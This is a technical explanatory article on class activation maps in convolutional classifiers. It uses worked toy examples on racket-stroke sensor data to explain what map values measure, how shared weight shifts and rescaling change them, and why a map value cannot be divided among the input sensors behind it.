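# Class activation maps: do they show the importance of single input features or only of combinations?

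## What a class activation map shows and what people ask of it

A class activation map is a heatmap over the input of a neural network that sorts images or time series into classes. It marks the positions that raised the network's score for one class. If a network labels a photograph "dome", the map for "dome" is brightest over the part that raised that score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced the technique for photographs in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) count it among the most widely used families of visual explanation in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*.

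A class activation map has one value per position, but the input usually has several numbers at each position, such as three colour values for a pixel or one reading per sensor for a time step. Researchers disagree, sometimes without noticing, about whether a high map value shows which of those numbers mattered.

### From input to class score

These networks are convolutional. Their input is a grid of numbers, and each number is an input feature, such as one sensor's reading at one time step or the red value of one pixel. A filter is a small set of weights, learned in training, that slides over the grid. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products.

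*Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) gives the simple example of a filter of length three whose weights all equal one third, which computes a moving average. A filter with weights 2, 0 and −1 instead gives 8 + 0 − 3 = 5 for the readings 4, 1, 3 and 2 + 0 − 6 = −4 for the readings 1, 5, 6. (Most filters also add a learned constant, the bias.) The network then applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the 5 stays 5 and the −4 becomes 0. The results are called activations, and the row of activations, one per position, is the filter's feature map. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to a sharp drop responds to it wherever it occurs.

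When the input has several series, the filter has weights for all of them. A filter eight steps long over six sensors has 48 weights. At each position it adds up 48 products, so its feature map is still a single row.

Networks stack such layers. *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) uses three, with 128, 256 and 128 filters of lengths 8, 5 and 3. Each filter in the second layer covers five positions in all 128 feature maps from the first, so it has 640 weights. An activation in the last layer depends indirectly, through the earlier layers, on a fairly wide stretch of the input (its receptive field).

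The network still has to turn its last feature maps into a decision. In the kind of network for which Zhou and colleagues devised their method, global average pooling replaces each feature map by its average over all positions. The network multiplies each average by a weight specific to the class and adds up the results. That sum is the class score. A final step, softmax, converts the scores $S_c$ into probabilities:

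$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Suppose a network that recognises racket strokes computes scores of 3 for a badminton smash, 1 for a badminton clear, and 0 for each of two squash strokes. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. The class activation map for the smash concerns the score of 3, not the 81% probability. It sums the last feature maps using the same class weights as the score, but without averaging over positions, so each position keeps its own value.

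### Two things called a channel

Papers use "channel" for two different things, and confusing them causes problems here. *Univariate Channel Fusion for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2026) uses it for a variable of the input, such as the x component of an accelerometer. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026), which presents an archive of test datasets, also uses it for input series.

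People who design networks often use "activation map" to mean the output of a filter instead. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) use it this way in *Network In Network*, as do Quinton and Chin in their university lecture slides, *CPEN400D Part12 convolutional neural networks*, which describe every channel beyond the first layer as the activation map of some lower-level feature. In the slides' example, an image enters with 3 channels, leaves the first layer with 48 and leaves the second with 128. The 3 input channels are colours. Each later channel is one filter's response to a mixture of all the channels entering its layer, not a measurement of anything outside the network.

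"Channel importance" can mean a ranking of sensors or a ranking of filters. Eshghi and colleagues use it in the second sense, for methods that remove or mask feature maps and observe how the score changes, but someone who works with accelerometers could easily think it means a ranking of sensors. The terms "input dimension", for one sensor's series or one colour layer, and "feature map", for a filter's output, avoid this confusion.

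### One strip of heat for six sensors

For a photograph, the map starts as a coarse grid. Two of the networks that Zhou and colleagues adapted produced maps of 14 × 14, or 196 values, which they stretched to the size of the image and drew in colour. Even a small colour photograph of 200 × 200 pixels has 120,000 input features.

Each class has its own map. For one photograph of a domed building, the "dome" map highlighted the rounded upper part, and the "palace" map highlighted the flat lower part. When Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on objects and reused it to recognise actions, the maps highlighted the toothbrush for "brushing teeth" and the chainsaw for "cutting trees", rather than the person.

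Time series from several sensors make the limits of the format easier to see. RacketSports, a widely used dataset, was recorded from students wearing a smartwatch while they played badminton or squash. According to *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018), the watch recorded the x, y and z readings of an accelerometer and a gyroscope ten times a second for three seconds. Each recording therefore has 6 input dimensions and 30 time steps, or 180 input features. The task is to tell apart four strokes: a squash forehand, a squash backhand, a badminton clear and a badminton smash.

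Boniol, Meftah and colleagues (2022), in *dCAM*, drew the class activation maps for one smash and one clear. Each map is a single heat strip over time, which marks the same window for all six curves. It shows when the distinctive part of the stroke happened, but it has no rows for the sensors, so a coach could not learn from it whether the wrist's rotation or its acceleration distinguished the smash. Boniol and colleagues write that each value gives the significance of a time index "regardless of the dimensions".

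### From regulariser to explanation

Lin and colleagues originally proposed global average pooling in 2013 as a regulariser, a way to keep a network from memorising its training examples. Image classifiers of the time usually ended in fully connected layers, in which every activation has its own weight for every output. Having so many weights makes it easy for a network to memorise, whereas averaging has no weights to learn.

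On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Lin and colleagues' network misclassified 11.59% of test images with a fully connected layer at the end, 10.88% when they added dropout, which switches off random activations during training, and 10.41% with global average pooling instead of the fully connected layer. The gain was modest, but they also plotted the last feature maps, one per class in their design, and noticed that the strongest activations lay roughly where the object was, even though they had trained the network with class labels and no locations.

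Zhou and colleagues turned that observation into a method. They replaced the fully connected layers in three well-known image networks with global average pooling followed by one layer of class weights. This usually lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. They then tested how well the maps located objects on ILSVRC 2014, a contest in recognising and locating objects in photographs. In the basic version, they kept the parts of the map above 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece.

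The top-5 localisation error is the share of images for which none of five guesses has both the right class and a well-fitting box. Their best network reached 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained on hand-drawn boxes. This comparison slightly favours their method. They chose the rule for picking boxes because it helped on the validation images, and without it the error was 42.9%. GoogLeNet, which has the same architecture as their best network, reached 26.7% when trained with boxes. Still, their result was striking in 2015 for a network trained without any boxes.

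That result was about finding objects, though. A network might recognise ducks by the water around them, and a map that correctly highlighted the water would then score badly. Eshghi and colleagues make the more general point that a map can overlap the object even when the network relied on the background, and that an accurate map can reveal an unwanted shortcut.

Wang and colleagues extended the method to time series in 2016. They tested their networks on 44 datasets and drew maps for two of them. On CBF, a dataset with three typical curve shapes, the map for one class highlighted a sharp drop and the map for another a long plateau. They wrote that the map finds "the contributing region in the raw data". Every example in the 44 datasets was a single series, so they could not ask which of several sensors mattered.

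Ismail Fawaz and colleagues made class activation maps for GunPoint, a dataset in which actors either drew a replica gun or pointed a finger while a camera tracked the hand. The camera tracked movement in two directions, but these were so closely correlated that the dataset keeps only the horizontal one. The maps from two different networks agreed well on that curve, with heat on the steep stretches and almost none on the flat ones. If the dataset had kept both directions, the same kind of map would have covered both without showing which one mattered.

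Researchers have since developed many variants. Eshghi and colleagues review 57 papers from 2016 onward, in computer vision alone, that create, refine or test such maps. They leave out the many studies that only print a map as an illustration, so the number of papers that use one must be far larger. The best-known variant, Grad-CAM, derives its weights from gradients and so works without global average pooling. Recent variants explain transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

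Eshghi and colleagues also observe that these methods are now used to answer several different questions. Some explain why a class scored high, others why it beat its closest rival, and others what shaped an internal representation with no class attached. These differences concern the output, but there has also been a separate ambiguity about the input from the start.

### Three questions about the same heatmap

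Someone who looks at the strip for a badminton smash may want to know which position mattered, meaning the moment in the three-second recording that made the stroke identifiable. Answering that requires 30 numbers, which is how many the map contains.

They may instead want to know which input feature at that moment mattered, such as the rotation about one axis or the acceleration along another. Answering that takes 180 numbers. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) formats such an answer as an array of the same shape as the data, with one attribution for every sensor at every time point. An attribution is a score meant to measure how much a part of the input contributed to the output.

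Or they may want to know which combination of input features mattered. For example, the score for a smash might rise only when fast rotation and hard acceleration coincide. This is an interaction, an effect of several features together that is not the sum of their separate effects. Even 180 separate attributions cannot express it, and 180 features form 16,110 pairs, not counting larger groups. Boniol and colleagues built some artificial datasets with this property, in which the two classes differ only in whether two patterns occur at the same time.

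People disagree about which of these questions they can answer with a class activation map. Hardly anyone doubts that it helps with the first, although "position" needs care because an activation also depends on the neighbourhood around it. Zhou and colleagues cautiously define a map value as the importance of the *activation* at a grid location. They connect that activation to the image by saying that they "expect" each filter to respond to some visual pattern within its receptive field. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the stronger claim that the method highlights "exactly which regions of an image are important for discrimination".

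Some later work treats the map as an answer to the second question. *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (2025) applies Grad-CAM and several related methods to single time series and treats each heatmap value as the importance of the corresponding value in the series. This interpretation seems harmless for one series, since the heatmap and the input have the same length, but it makes no sense with six sensors, because each heatmap value then corresponds to six readings.

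*ProtoTSNet* (2025) describes the class activation maps of LITEMVTime, a classifier for multivariate time series, as scores for time stamps. It notes that finding the relevant sensors with Grad-CAM requires a specially designed network. Boniol and colleagues write that "no information can be retrieved" from an ordinary map about which dimension is significant.

On the third question, the map does not show which combinations of input features matter, even though many features go into each map value. When a filter adds 48 products, only the sum goes on to the next layer, so the map identifies neither the important reading nor the important group of readings. Giving the map more rows does not solve this by itself. Boniol and colleagues redesigned the network so that its map had as many rows as there were sensors, and found that a high value in a row still pointed to the whole combination of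 series that the network had processed there. They needed a further procedure to get from the combination to a single sensor.

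## How global average pooling produces the map, and what its values measure

What goes into a map value follows from a few lines of arithmetic. Let $A_k(i)$ be the activation of filter $k$ in the last convolutional layer at position $i$, let $n$ be the number of positions, and let $w_k^c$ be the weight that links filter $k$ to class $c$. The class score is the weighted sum of the averaged feature maps plus a learned constant $b_c$, the class bias:

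$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_i A_k(i)$$

The weight $w_k^c$ is the same at every position, so it can move inside the average, and the two sums can change places:

$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i M_c(i), \qquad M_c(i) = \sum_k w_k^c A_k(i)$$

$M_c(i)$ is the class activation map. Zhou and colleagues pooled with a plain sum, without dividing by $n$, so their map values add up to the score instead of averaging to it. This only rescales the values. They also set the bias to zero because the bias hardly affected accuracy. Wang and colleagues repeated the derivation for time series, with time as the only index.

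A toy version of the stroke recogniser has two filters, four positions and no biases. The weights for the two filters are 2 and −1 for the badminton smash class, and 0 and 1 for the clear class.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Filter 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Smash map | 2 | 10 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| Clear map | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

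At position 2, the smash map has the value 2 × 6 − 1 × 2 = 10. The map's average over the four positions is 3, and the network gets the same result by pooling first, since 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3.

The order of the sums can be swapped because averaging is linear. This would not work with global max pooling, which keeps only each filter's strongest activation, since that activation may sit at a different position for every filter. Zhou and colleagues preferred averaging because an average rises with every part of the object that a filter responds to, whereas a maximum depends on only one. On the ILSVRC validation images, the two methods classified about equally well, but the top-5 localisation error was 43.0% with averaging and 45.3% with max pooling.

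### What is exact

Setting all last-layer activations at position $i$ to zero, while leaving the others unchanged, lowers the class score by exactly $M_c(i)/n$. In the example, zeroing position 2 lowers the smash's score by 10/4 = 2.5, from 3 to 0.5. Zeroing position 4 instead raises the score from 3 to 3.5, because the map value there is negative. Zeroing both lowers it by 2, the sum of the two separate effects.

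So neither positions nor filters interact in their effect on the score from the last layer onward. If the network has learned to raise the score for fast rotation only when it coincides with hard acceleration, earlier layers combined the two before the network computed the activations in the table.

$M_c(i)$ is computed from activations and does not give the score the network would produce if a gyroscope reading were set to zero, partly because each activation already mixes many input features. Zeroing the reading can change the activations at every position whose receptive field includes it, and it can switch a filter on or off by moving the filter's sum across zero. To learn the new score, one has to run the network again.

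Even within the last layer, a position can have a map value of zero even though each filter's response there affects the score. A position with activations 1 and 2, for example, would get 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 on the smash map. Removing the whole position would not change the score, but removing either filter's response alone would.

The map leaves out the bias $b_c$ because it belongs to no position. *CAPE* (Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, 2024) adds $b_c$ to every map value, which makes the average equal the full score. But a corrected value divided by $n$ no longer equals the effect of removing the activations at that position.

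### Different maps for the same probabilities

Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding the same vector $v$ to every class's weights also shifts all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes every map by $\sum_k v_k A_k(i)$, which varies by position.

Suppose we subtract 3 from every class's weight for filter 1 in the toy recogniser and add 3 to every class's weight for filter 2. The smash class then has weights −1 and 2, and the clear class has weights −3 and 4.

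| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smash map, before | 2 | 10 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| Smash map, after | −1 | −2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Clear map, before | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Clear map, after | −3 | −10 | −3 | 8 | −2 |
| Smash minus clear, before and after | 2 | 8 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

All scores have dropped by 3, including those of the two squash strokes, so the smash still has a probability of 81%. The new network's probabilities would match the old network's on every other recording too. But the peak of the smash map has moved from position 2 to position 4.

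Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, derived this effect for a change to a single filter's weights, and pointed out that it can reverse the sign of a filter's contribution as well as change its size. In a numerical check, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) rewrote a random ten-class layer in 100 ways, each including a shared shift of this kind. Across 1,000 test vectors, no probability changed by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

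The last row of the table is the same before and after. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, recommend such differences in place of single maps and call them ContrastiveCAMs. Without biases, the differences determine the probability completely:

$$P_c = \left(\sum_j \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(M_c(i) - M_j(i)\big)\Big)\right)^{-1}$$

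To get one map per class instead of one per pair of classes, they subtract the average of all classes' maps from each class's map, which also cancels any shift the maps share. They add that an image patch has no influence on the prediction if all the differences there are zero. This is true of the activations at that position, because they then add the same amount to every class's score. But the patch itself may still influence the prediction, because it also feeds into activations at neighbouring positions.

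Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) argue in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that one can add the same function of the input to all scores without changing a prediction, so single scores are "meaningless on their own". They hypothesize that explanations computed from single scores still look orderly in practice because the scores also act as a rough model of what inputs of each class look like. When they trained networks to improve that model, the explanations became more orderly.

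The gradients of the usual training loss with respect to the different classes' weights add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never moves the average weight vector. With many classes and small random starting weights, that average begins near zero, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls it closer to zero. Shifts as large as the one in the table are then unlikely, and subtracting the class average should change the maps very little. Adam, the training algorithm that Wang and colleagues used for their time series networks, scales the step for each weight separately, so it can move the average.

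The ambiguity causes more trouble when someone uses a network's own maps to train it. Setpal and Liu wanted image classifiers to rely less on the background, so they penalised map values outside the object. If the penalty applies to ordinary maps, the network can reduce it by shifting every class's map in the same way, while still relying on the background as much as before.

They suspect that this explains some disappointing results of earlier methods. On photographs with replaced backgrounds, using maps of 7 × 7 positions, normal training reached 74.8% accuracy. GALS and EBL, two earlier methods that train on ordinary maps, reached 73.8% and 74.8%, while training on map differences reached 75.8%. With maps of 14 × 14 positions, both earlier methods beat normal training but were still less accurate than training on map differences.

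Their largest gain came on a two-class dataset of waterbirds and landbirds, where the test birds appear against the "wrong" background. Training on map differences gave 73.3% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for GALS. A two-class network with a single output has no ambiguity to remove because its score is already a difference, so the gain must come from another part of their method.

Oh and Noh remove the ambiguity another way, by copying the final layers of a trained network and retraining the copy to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so that a shared shift would change the outputs. To test the resulting maps, they multiplied each image by its heatmap and measured how much confidence the classifier lost. For the ResNet-50 network and photographs of 200 bird species, the new maps reduced the loss from 44.2% to 13.9%. For the VGG-16 network and 196 car models, they increased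 it from 31.5% to 43.6%, which is hard to reconcile with Oh and Noh's remark that the few reversals are minor. The new maps also describe the retrained copy, not the original layers, which still make the prediction.

*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) reserves a fixed group of last-layer filters for each class and averages over the whole group, so the class map is the mean of the group's feature maps and there are no class weights to shift. It also replaces softmax with division by the sum of the scores, so, unlike with softmax, adding a constant to all scores changes the output. The drawback is that no activation can count against a class directly, because every map value is zero or positive.

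### Clipping and rescaling

The heatmaps in publications are rarely the raw values of $M_c$. Before drawing a map, people usually rescale it to run from 0 to 1, in one of two ways:

$$\frac{\max(0, M_c(i))}{\max_j M_c(j)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{M_c(i) - \min_j M_c(j)}{\max_j M_c(j) - \min_j M_c(j)}$$

Max rescaling, on the left, turns the smash map 2, 10, 2, −2 into 0.2, 1, 0.2, 0. Min-max rescaling, on the right, turns it into 0.33, 1, 0.33, 0. In both versions position 4 looks irrelevant, although it lowered the score. The usual reason for clipping negative values to 0 is that they probably belong to other classes. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) gives this reason for Grad-CAM. It is often a fair guess, and position 4 does support the clear in this example, but evidence against a class also helps explain that class's score.

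Rescaling also discards magnitude. The clear map 0, 2, 0, 2 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, so position 2 is equally bright on both heatmaps even though it contributed five times as much to the smash as to the clear. Chowdhury and colleagues show the same problem with a photograph of a sled dog. Its maps for "Siberian Husky" and "Alaskan Malamute" look alike, and subtracting one from the other reveals little. Dividing all classes' maps by the same maximum makes them comparable again.

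Giving each map its own scale also makes inputs harder to compare. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends using one scale for a whole set of heatmaps, fixed at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme values do not dominate. *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) uses a common scale for medical images. On this scale, images in which the model was more confident of disease also received more heat, but this did not reliably happen when each map had its own scale.

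Another weakness of min-max rescaling is that it sets the zero point at the lowest value, however extreme. If position 4 had the value −40 instead of −2, the smash map would become 0.84, 1, 0.84, 0, and would highlight nearly the whole recording. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found such "sinkhole" values in many photographs, where they made the box around the object expand to fill the image. They proposed using a low percentile of the map as the zero point.

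On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, class activation maps scored 62.4 for localisation with min-max rescaling, 63.5 with max rescaling and 64.2 with percentile rescaling, averaged over three networks. With min-max rescaling, the six localisation methods compared, which date from 2015 onward, scored between 61.1 and 62.6. Changing the rescaling therefore made a slightly larger difference (1.8 points) than changing the method (1.5 points).

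### The charges in *Keep CALM*

In *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) make the most thorough criticism of the map as a measure of importance. (The first author is Jae Myung Kim, whereas Jeesoo Kim led the study of rescaling.) The best description they could find for a value on the heatmap was a feature value from before pooling and softmax, scaled relative to the image's maximum, and they doubt that even experts could make much sense of it. They then test the map against three requirements from the literature on attribution, each time treating a rescaled map as an explanation of a probability. The raw map does better against these requirements as an explanation of the score.

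Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to have the same map. Kim and colleagues add a constant to all scores, which changes the map but not the probabilities. This is a valid objection to the raw map if the function being explained outputs probabilities. Someone explaining the score can reply that the two networks compute different scores, so their maps should differ. Kim and colleagues concede that min-max rescaling removes the constant, but it cannot remove a shift that varies with position. After rescaling, the smash map is 0.33, 1, 0.33, 0 with the original weights and 0.17, 0, 0.17, 1 with the changed weights.

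Under the sensitivity requirement, a position should get the value zero if and only if altering it has no effect on the output. Both kinds of rescaling fail. Max rescaling gives zero to every position that counted against the class. Min-max rescaling gives zero to the lowest value, so on a map with the values 3, 5 and 9, the position with the value 3 would get zero even though it supported the class. The raw map passes if "altering" means setting all activations at a position to zero and the output is the score. It fails for changes to a single activation, because contributions can cancel, and it is not guaranteed to pass for changes to the input.

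Completeness means that the values add up to the output. The rescaled smash map adds up to 1.4, which is neither the score of 3 nor the probability of 0.81. The raw map's average equals the score, apart from the bias, so whether it fails completeness depends only on which output is chosen.

Chowdhury and colleagues explain that applying softmax at each position of the raw map and averaging the results does not make the map complete for probabilities. If smash and clear were the only two classes, the network would give the smash a probability of 88%. Softmax at each of the four positions gives 88%, almost 100%, 88% and 2%, which average 69%.

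### A map made of probabilities

Kim and colleagues' class activation latent mapping (CALM) treats the location of the decisive cue as an unknown that the network has to estimate. One branch of the network gives each position a probability of holding the cue. Another gives class probabilities for each position, assuming the cue is there. The map value for a class at each position is the product of the two probabilities. The network's predicted probability for that class is the sum of these values over all positions, which is an average of the class probabilities weighted by how likely each position is to hold the cue.

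If two positions hold the cue with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and they indicate a smash with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, the smash map's values are 0.63 and 0.06, and the network gives a smash a probability of 69%. Each value in the map is the probability that the cue was at that position and that the class is a smash.

Nobody labels the cue's location in the training data, so Kim and colleagues tried two ways of learning it. CALM-ML adjusts the network only to make the correct class more probable. CALM-EM also uses the network's current estimate of the location as a target for further training.

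To test the maps, Kim and colleagues needed images for which the decisive parts are known. They used photographs of 200 bird species, annotated with 312 attributes, such as a black crown or a black wing, and with the location of each bird's parts. They chose the 191 pairs of species whose attributes differ in at most three of seven body parts. For every photograph, they subtracted one species' map from the other's and checked whether the largest differences fell on the parts that differed between the two species. They scored the result by average precision, which would be 100 if all pixels of those parts ranked first.

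| Method | Species pairs differing in one part | All 191 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best gradient method | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| Class activation map | 24.1 | 29.6 |
| CALM-ML | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| CALM-EM | 30.4 | 34.3 |

CALM-EM did best, but the comparison has several problems. CALM-ML satisfies the three requirements as well as CALM-EM does, yet it scored below the ordinary map. Meeting the requirements was therefore not enough, and CALM-EM's gain seems to come from how it learns the location. Kim and colleagues also define the ordinary map as already rescaled, each class by its own maximum, which distorts the differences between classes that they then measured. The difference between two raw maps would have been a stronger baseline. Finally, a network may tell two species apart by something other than the annotated parts, such as the typical background, and a faithful map would then score lower.

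The new design was usually less accurate than the standard network. On ImageNet, the standard network classified 74.5% of images correctly, CALM-EM 70.4% and CALM-ML 70.6%. On OpenImages, a collection of everyday objects, the standard network scored 72.1%, CALM-EM 70.1% and CALM-ML 70.9%. On the birds, CALM-EM scored slightly higher than the standard network, 71.8% against 70.6%, but CALM-ML scored only 59.6%. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the simple final step, which leaves more of the processing to the earlier layers. CALM also cannot explain a standard network already in use, because it requires training new final layers.

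CALM's claim to implementation invariance is also somewhat doubtful. Two CALM networks can give the same class probabilities but divide them differently among positions, because only the sum over positions affects the prediction. The map is unique given the network's joint estimate of class and location, but no data determine the location part of that estimate.

CAPE, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, also multiplies a class probability at each position by a weight for that position, so its values add up to a prediction. It can reuse an existing network by training a new output layer to imitate the old one. The values then explain the new layer's prediction, and the two layers do not always predict the same class. Chowdhury and colleagues found that these maps did worse than ordinary ones on common tests, because they highlight the regions that distinguish similar classes, such as huskies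 and malamutes, and suppress the regions those classes share. They therefore offer a second version that restores the shared regions, but its values no longer add up to the prediction.

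## Why one map value cannot be divided among the input features behind it

A map value divides exactly among the filters of the last layer, because each filter adds its activation times its class weight. Dividing it further, among the input features behind those activations, is difficult for two reasons. An ordinary filter adds up all the sensors in the first layer, so the map doesn't show their separate contributions. And once a ReLU has acted on the sum, each sensor's contribution depends partly on how we define it.

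### Where the sensors merge

Let $x_d(t)$ be the reading of sensor $d$ at time step $t$, let $w_{d,k}$ be a first-layer filter's weight for that sensor at offset $k$ from the filter's position, and let $b$ be the filter's bias. The activation at position $i$ is

$$A(i) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_d \sum_k w_{d,k}\, x_d(i+k)\Big)$$

The outer sum runs over the sensors. Boniol and colleagues attribute the map's missing rows to this sum, writing that the ordinary network "mixes all dimensions in the first convolutional layer".

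LITEMV, a small classifier for multivariate series, merges the sensors in its first layer, although it seems to keep them apart for longer. *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues, 2024) presents the network. (Ali Ismail-Fawaz is not the Hassan Ismail Fawaz who led the 2018 review.) The design saves weights by running one filter over each series separately and then forming weighted sums across the series. The paper's formula has no ReLU between these two steps, so each weighted sum equals the output of an ordinary filter over all the series.

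Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues used this network to judge whether patients had performed rehabilitation exercises well. Each recording follows 18 joints in three dimensions over 748 time steps, which makes 54 series and 40,392 input features, but the map has only 748 values. They interpret each value as the contribution of the whole pose at that time step, which is sensible, except that neighbouring poses also affect the value.

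The same merging happens to the three colours of a photograph, where it is rarely a problem. Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* that all three colours usually carry necessary information, whereas in time series data some of the series often contribute nothing or even hinder classification. One of their datasets contains jumps that an accelerometer recorded along three axes. According to domain experts, good and faulty jumps differ mostly on the y axis, which an ordinary class activation map cannot single out.

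### Two sensors and one filter

The problem already appears in a network small enough to work out by hand. Suppose there are two sensors, a single time step, one filter, a class weight of 1 and no class bias. The average over one position is just the value at that position, so the activation, the map value and the class score are all the same number. Let the filter compute

$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

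The readings (1, 1) give a map value of 1. So do the readings (2, 0).

One way to measure a sensor's contribution is to replace its reading with a baseline, here zero, and see how far the score drops. This drop is the reading's removal importance. For the readings (1, 1), removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. For (2, 0), removing the first reading also lowers the score to 0, but removing the second changes nothing.

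The filter and the map value are the same in both cases, but the removal importances are 1 and 1 in one case and 1 and 0 in the other. No rule that uses only the map value could produce both results.

Removal importances have an awkward property, though. For (1, 1) they add up to 2, while the score is only 1. Shapley values avoid this. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe how they carry over to models. Start with every feature at its baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time in a random order, and credit each feature with the change it causes. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

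$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, and $F(S)$ is the score when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest are at the baseline.

With two sensors, there are only two orders. For the readings (1, 1), the score stays at 0 after one sensor is added and rises to 1 after the other, whichever comes first, so each sensor gets 0.5. For (2, 0), the sensor that reads 2 raises the score by 1 in both orders, so the Shapley values are 1 and 0.

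If the filter instead has weights of 1 and −1 and no bias, then $M = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and the readings (3, 2) again produce a map value of 1. If the first sensor's reading is added first, it raises the score by 3, and the second sensor's reading then lowers it by 2. If the second sensor's reading is added first, the score doesn't change, because the ReLU turns −2 into 0. The first sensor's reading then raises the score by 1. Averaged over both orders, the first sensor contributes 2 and the second −1. A map value can therefore be positive even when one of the readings behind it counts against the class, and a heatmap would show the whole time step as evidence for the class.

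A real network has many filters, and a second filter may give different outputs for readings that produce the same output in the first. For example, the filter $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ gives 0 for (1, 1) and 2 for (2, 0), so the network can still contain the difference between the two cases. But the map adds up the filters, weighted by class, and has only one number for each time step even with 128 filters. If the second filter has a class weight of zero, both cases still have a map value of 1. Anyone who has the network and the recording can compute Shapley values by running the network on altered inputs, but those runs provide information that the map does not contain.

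*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) shows that, with global average pooling, a class activation map divides the score among positions in the last layer exactly as Shapley values would if each position, with all its activations, were one player. This works because the positions do not interact from that layer onward. In SHAP, the best-known application of Shapley values to models, the players are the input features, so the guarantee for positions does not apply to them.

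Shapley values for input features also take much more computation. An exact calculation needs the score for every possible set of features, which means four runs for two sensors but about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ for the 180 input features of a racket stroke. SHAP therefore uses approximations. Serramazza and colleagues reduced the number of features by cutting each series into ten segments and treating each segment as one feature. A jump recorded on three axes then had 30 features instead of 1,788.

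### What the sensors do together

Removal importance and the Shapley value disagree about the readings (1, 1) because the two sensors interact. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, define the interaction of two features as follows, for the case where all other features are at the baseline:

$$\delta_{12} = F(\{1,2\}) - F(\{1\}) - F(\{2\}) + F(\varnothing)$$

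It is zero if switching on one feature has the same effect whether or not the other is already on. The three cases so far compare like this:

| Filter and readings | Map value | Effect of each sensor alone | Interaction | Removal importance | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), readings (1, 1) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), readings (2, 0) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
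| ReLU(x₁ − x₂), readings (3, 2) | 1 | 3 and 0 | −2 | 1 and −2 | 2 and −1 |

With two features, removal importance is the sensor's effect on its own plus the whole interaction, and the Shapley value is that effect plus half the interaction. The two measures are therefore equal when there is no interaction.

In this example the interaction comes from the ReLU. Without it, each reading would add its weight times its value regardless of the other reading, and all the measures would give the same result. They also give the same result with a ReLU if the filter's sum stays at or above zero whichever readings one removes. For example, all the measures divide the output of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ for the readings (1, 1), which is 2, into 1 and 1. The map does not show this division, since the readings (2, 0) would also give 2.

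Shapley values can also hide whether both readings are necessary or either one is enough. Suppose the network has two filters, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ with a class weight of 1 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ with a class weight of −1. The readings (1, 1) give a map value of 2 − 1 = 1. Removing either reading gives 1 − 0 = 1, so either sensor is enough by itself. The removal importances are both 0 and the interaction is −1, but the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5, just as in the case where both readings were necessary. Someone planning the next recording could leave out one of the sensors here, but not in that earlier case.

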